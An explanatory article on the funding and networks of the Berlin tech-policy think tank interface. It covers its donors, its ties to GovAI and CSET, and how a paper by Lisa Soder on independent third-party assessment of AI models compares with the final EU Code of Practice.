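Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Moskovitz finances, has also funded the Berlin think tank interface. GovAI and interface have a donor in common, study the same subjects, have published together, and have employed some of the same people at different times. The documented links between interface and CSET are a shared donor and similar research subjects. No formal partnership with GovAI or CSET is known, and interface's *Financial Transparency* describes the organisation as "not affiliated with any public or private institution".

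### Shared funders

In March 2022 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, granted SNV €390,528 (about $444,000) under its programme on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *Stiftung Neue Verantwortung — AI Policy Analysis* describes the grant as support for data-driven reports on the movement of AI talent and the global microchip supply chain. Companies need skilled people and chips to build advanced models, so research on where these are concentrated can help show who is able to build them.

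Open Philanthropy has also funded CSET and GovAI. A common donor may introduce organisations to each other, but it is weak evidence that they cooperate or agree.

Coefficient Giving was still one of interface's five largest funders in 2024, out of 27:

| Funder | Amount in 2024 | Purpose | Share of all listed contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| William and Flora Hewlett Foundation | €606,000 | Core costs, cybersecurity | 22% |
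| Luminate | €350,000 | Core costs | 13% |
| Federal Government Commissioner for Culture and the Media | €346,000 | Platform regulation | 13% |
| Stiftung Mercator | €305,000 | Platform regulation, chips, data science | 11% |
| Coefficient Giving | €219,000 | Data science, chips, core costs | 8% |

The percentages depend on the total used. The contributions on interface's list add up to about €2.73 million, but the same page gives its 2024 income as €1.86 million, which would raise Coefficient Giving's share to 12 percent. Its annual accounts, *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, show operating income of about €2.33 million for 2024, which would make the share 9 percent. Part of the difference may be money that interface had received but not yet spent.

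Coefficient Giving's donation had no binding restrictions, and interface assigned it to data science, chips and core costs rather than to AI governance. Core funding can support any programme, so some of the donation may still have helped the AI governance team. The only listed grant solely for AI governance was €32,000 from the Carl Zeiss Stiftung, a German foundation.

The German federal government gave more money than Coefficient Giving did. Its funding included the culture commissioner's grant and €110,000 from the Foreign Office for work on cybersecurity.

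A year later, interface's funding had shifted further towards German donors. *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), its entry in the German Bundestag's lobby register, lists donations of about €1.6 million for 2025. Stiftung Mercator gave almost €900,000, more than half of the total. The Carl Zeiss Stiftung gave between €260,001 and €270,000 for research on the AI workforce in Germany and Europe, a subject close to one that Open Philanthropy had funded in 2022. No other donor gave more than 10 percent of the total, so Coefficient Giving contributed at most about €162,000, if it gave anything.

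### Money from companies

The think tank interface "generally" refuses money from companies its work affects, limits each company's donation to 5 percent of its budget, and has a rule against using corporate money for individual projects.

Company donations are small. In 2024 Siemens gave €25,000 for core costs, and the consultancy HiSolutions gave €10,000 for cybersecurity policy. The HiSolutions donation seems to conflict with the rule on individual projects, since interface lists it under one programme. Siemens develops industrial AI, so AI regulation affects it, though the word "generally" allows interface to make exceptions.

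The rules do not cover foundations whose wealth came from technology companies. Hewlett's fortune came from Hewlett-Packard, Luminate's from eBay and Coefficient Giving's mainly from Facebook. The three foundations provided about 43 percent of the contributions listed for 2024. Such a foundation may have no stake in the company that made its founder rich, so its money raises a different concern from a donation by a company that wants a particular rule.

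### Joint work with GovAI

Lisa Soder is the clearest link between interface and GovAI. Besides her fellowship there, she wrote two papers with GovAI researchers while at interface.

The first was a paper for ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2024. According to interface's *Position Paper at ICML*, Soder wrote it with Ben Bucknall of GovAI and two researchers from Stanford. They examined policy documents from the EU, the United States and China, and argued that governments lacked some of the technical tools and expertise needed to carry out their AI plans.

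The second, much larger project was *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), which catalogues technical problems that make AI hard to govern. It sorts them by task, such as assessing a model or verifying a developer's statements about it, and by whether the task concerns data, computing power, models or their use. One problem is how to give outside researchers access to a model without making it easier to steal.

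Five of the 33 authors gave GovAI as an affiliation, and Bucknall did his part of the work there. Soder was the only author from interface. With so many contributors, any two may hardly have worked together, and authorship did not imply agreement with the whole paper.

The paper does connect Soder with people who later shaped EU policy. The Commission appointed nine independent experts to lead drafting of the Code of Practice's chapter on safety and security. Four of them had been her co-authors: Yoshua Bengio, Anka Reuel, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Markus Anderljung. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives Anderljung's affiliation as GovAI. Soder therefore probably had easier access to the drafters than most people who commented on the Code.

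### Shared subjects with CSET

CSET's research areas include "Workforce" and "Supply Chains", which match the two subjects of SNV's 2022 grant. Like interface, CSET emphasises data-driven research for policy-makers. Both published analyses of the Code of Practice in July 2025, and CSET's focused on the safety and security chapter.

These similarities could have arisen without any contact between the two, since talent and chips were obvious subjects for a technology think tank and the Code was a major event in AI regulation. interface does have a documented financial relationship with another Washington think tank, the Atlantic Council, which paid it €55,000 in fees in 2024 for cybersecurity work.

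### The paper on third-party assessment

*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) is a clear example of cooperation between think tanks on EU rules. Amin Oueslati was a senior associate at The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. Nicolas Moës of the same organisation was another co-author of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* and wrote about the AI value chain with Küspert in 2023.

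The paper appeared during the Code's last round of drafting. Soder and Oueslati wanted independent experts to examine how a provider manages risk and to test its model before release. Industry representatives opposed making this compulsory.

Their main argument was that a company testing its own model has a conflict of interest. It has a financial reason to reach a favourable result and, because methods for testing AI are not settled, considerable freedom to choose a test that the model will pass. They cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as companies where internal checks had failed. EU law already requires outside assessment of medical devices, some machines and very large online platforms, and they questioned exempting the most powerful AI models from a requirement that applies to syringes and boilers.

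Soder and Oueslati also answered the objection that the rule would hold back innovation. In their view, Europe will benefit from AI mostly by using it in industry. A small firm that builds a product on someone else's model usually cannot make the developer prove that the model is safe, so an independent assessment would give the firm information it could not otherwise get. The cost would be minor for developers that spend millions or billions on training. The point about cost is less convincing for small model providers, although Soder and Oueslati expected a larger market for assessments to bring prices down.

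The paper made three recommendations:

1. Third-party assessment should be the default, with an exemption only if a provider cannot find a qualified assessor within four weeks.
2. The AI Office should accredit assessors and protect the commercial secrets that companies share with them.
3. The AI Office and member states should help create a market for assessments through grants and competitions, and consider building up their own testing bodies.

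### What the final Code contains

The final Code is close to the first recommendation. Appendix 3.5, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to having independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. This applies only to models with systemic risk, and the drafters assumed it would affect about 5 to 15 providers.

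There are two exemptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already met the Code's conditions. Among other things, it must not score higher on relevant capability tests, and there must be no known differences that would materially increase the risk. Soder and Oueslati had not proposed this exemption. The second applies if a provider searches early and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A provider that uses this exemption must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

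The appendix only partly meets the second recommendation. Evaluators must have relevant expertise and information security and agree to protect confidential information, but the provider appoints them, and the appendix includes no accreditation scheme. The third recommendation was mostly about public spending, which a code for companies could not settle.

The similarities do not prove that the paper influenced the Code. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reports that the first draft already called for independent testing before release. The third draft, published nine days before the paper, also called for external experts to evaluate models with systemic risk, according to the British industry association techUK (2025). The four-week search is the most specific match, but the Code also uses 20 business days as an example of enough time for an evaluation,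 so the drafters may have chosen the period independently.

Other groups wanted similar rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which had published Küspert's value-chain article, welcomed changes in the third draft that made it harder for providers to avoid independent assessment. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published after the final version appeared, the human rights organisation WITNESS still regretted the lack of a "more robust" requirement.

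On 17 July 2025, a week after the final Code appeared, interface published *From Code to Compliance* (2025), which Soder wrote with Ema Prović, a policy officer in the AI Office. They argued that the Code's success would depend on whether the office could recruit enough experts and withstand pressure from the US government. According to a disclosure note, the views were their own, and the Commission may review its staff's publications for accuracy and sensitive information.

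Soder was still at interface when the brief came out, so she probably joined the AI Office later. By then she had worked with at least one AI Office official, which may have been more useful to her than interface's links with other think tanks.

### Partners in Germany and Europe

Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) had worked with the German government on AI well before the AI Act. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy* describes a project with the Foreign Office and the "Mercator Institute", which may mean Stiftung Mercator or a research institute with a similar name.

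The project looked at how diplomats should respond to AI. Germany and Europe depended on other countries for data, hardware, software and skilled people. Governments could also use facial and speech recognition to control their populations. SNV thought that embassies were well placed to follow such developments abroad, but that the foreign service needed more expertise. It also wanted diplomats to understand the technical bodies that set AI standards, because those bodies could make political decisions too.

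The Foreign Office has remained a partner, giving interface between €260,001 and €270,000 in 2025 for two cybersecurity projects, one on software supply chain safety and one on China's cyber operations. interface's ties with Stiftung Mercator and the Foreign Office are thus older and better documented than those with CSET.

interface does not appear to have been a founding participant in a newer European network on similar subjects. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *European Network for Technological Resilience and Sovereignty (ETRS)* (2025) announced the network in Berlin on 17 November 2025. Its four founders were Bertelsmann Stiftung, CEPS, the AI & Society Institute in France and the Polish Economic Institute. They want to map Europe's dependence on foreign technology, including AI and semiconductors, and develop policies to reduce it.

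Commons Network's *We announce the European Network for Technological Resilience and Sovereignty* (2025) names 17 members, and interface is not among them. It may have joined later, since the network invited other think tanks to apply.

### The debate over philanthropic influence

Common funding could narrow the range of views that reach regulators. If several organisations with the same donor advise the same regulator, officials may hear similar arguments from groups that seem independent of one another. This can happen even if the donor does not dictate anyone's conclusions, because it chooses which organisations and subjects to support, and researchers without its support may struggle to continue their work.

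interface relies on disclosure and a mixture of funders to protect its independence. It publishes what each funder gave, for which programme and with what restrictions. Its policy is that funders have no influence over its subjects, methods, proposals or public positions.

The part about subjects is hard to accept without qualification. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant was for reports on two subjects, and several donations in 2024 were restricted to one programme. interface may have chosen the subjects before looking for money, but funders still affected which projects it could afford. Unrestricted grants, such as those from Luminate and the Robert Bosch Stiftung, leave it more freedom.

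Having many funders also protects interface less if one of them dominates. In 2024 no donor gave more than about a quarter of the listed contributions, but Stiftung Mercator's share of donations in 2025 was much larger. Losing Mercator would now probably hurt interface more than losing Coefficient Giving.

In the German lobby register, interface reported spending between €30,001 and €40,000 on lobbying in 2025, with the equivalent of 0.3 full-time employees. Its nine listed policy proposals include training for workers and rules for AI data centres, but none concerns the Code of Practice. The register covers lobbying of the German parliament and federal government, so it would not include contacts with the AI Office.

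The Commission heard from both sides of the dispute over third-party assessment. Companies opposed a compulsory rule, while groups concerned with human rights and AI safety supported outside scrutiny. Soder's connections to four of the nine drafters are a better reason for concern than Coefficient Giving's modest contribution to interface's budget, though specialists in a small field often know one another.
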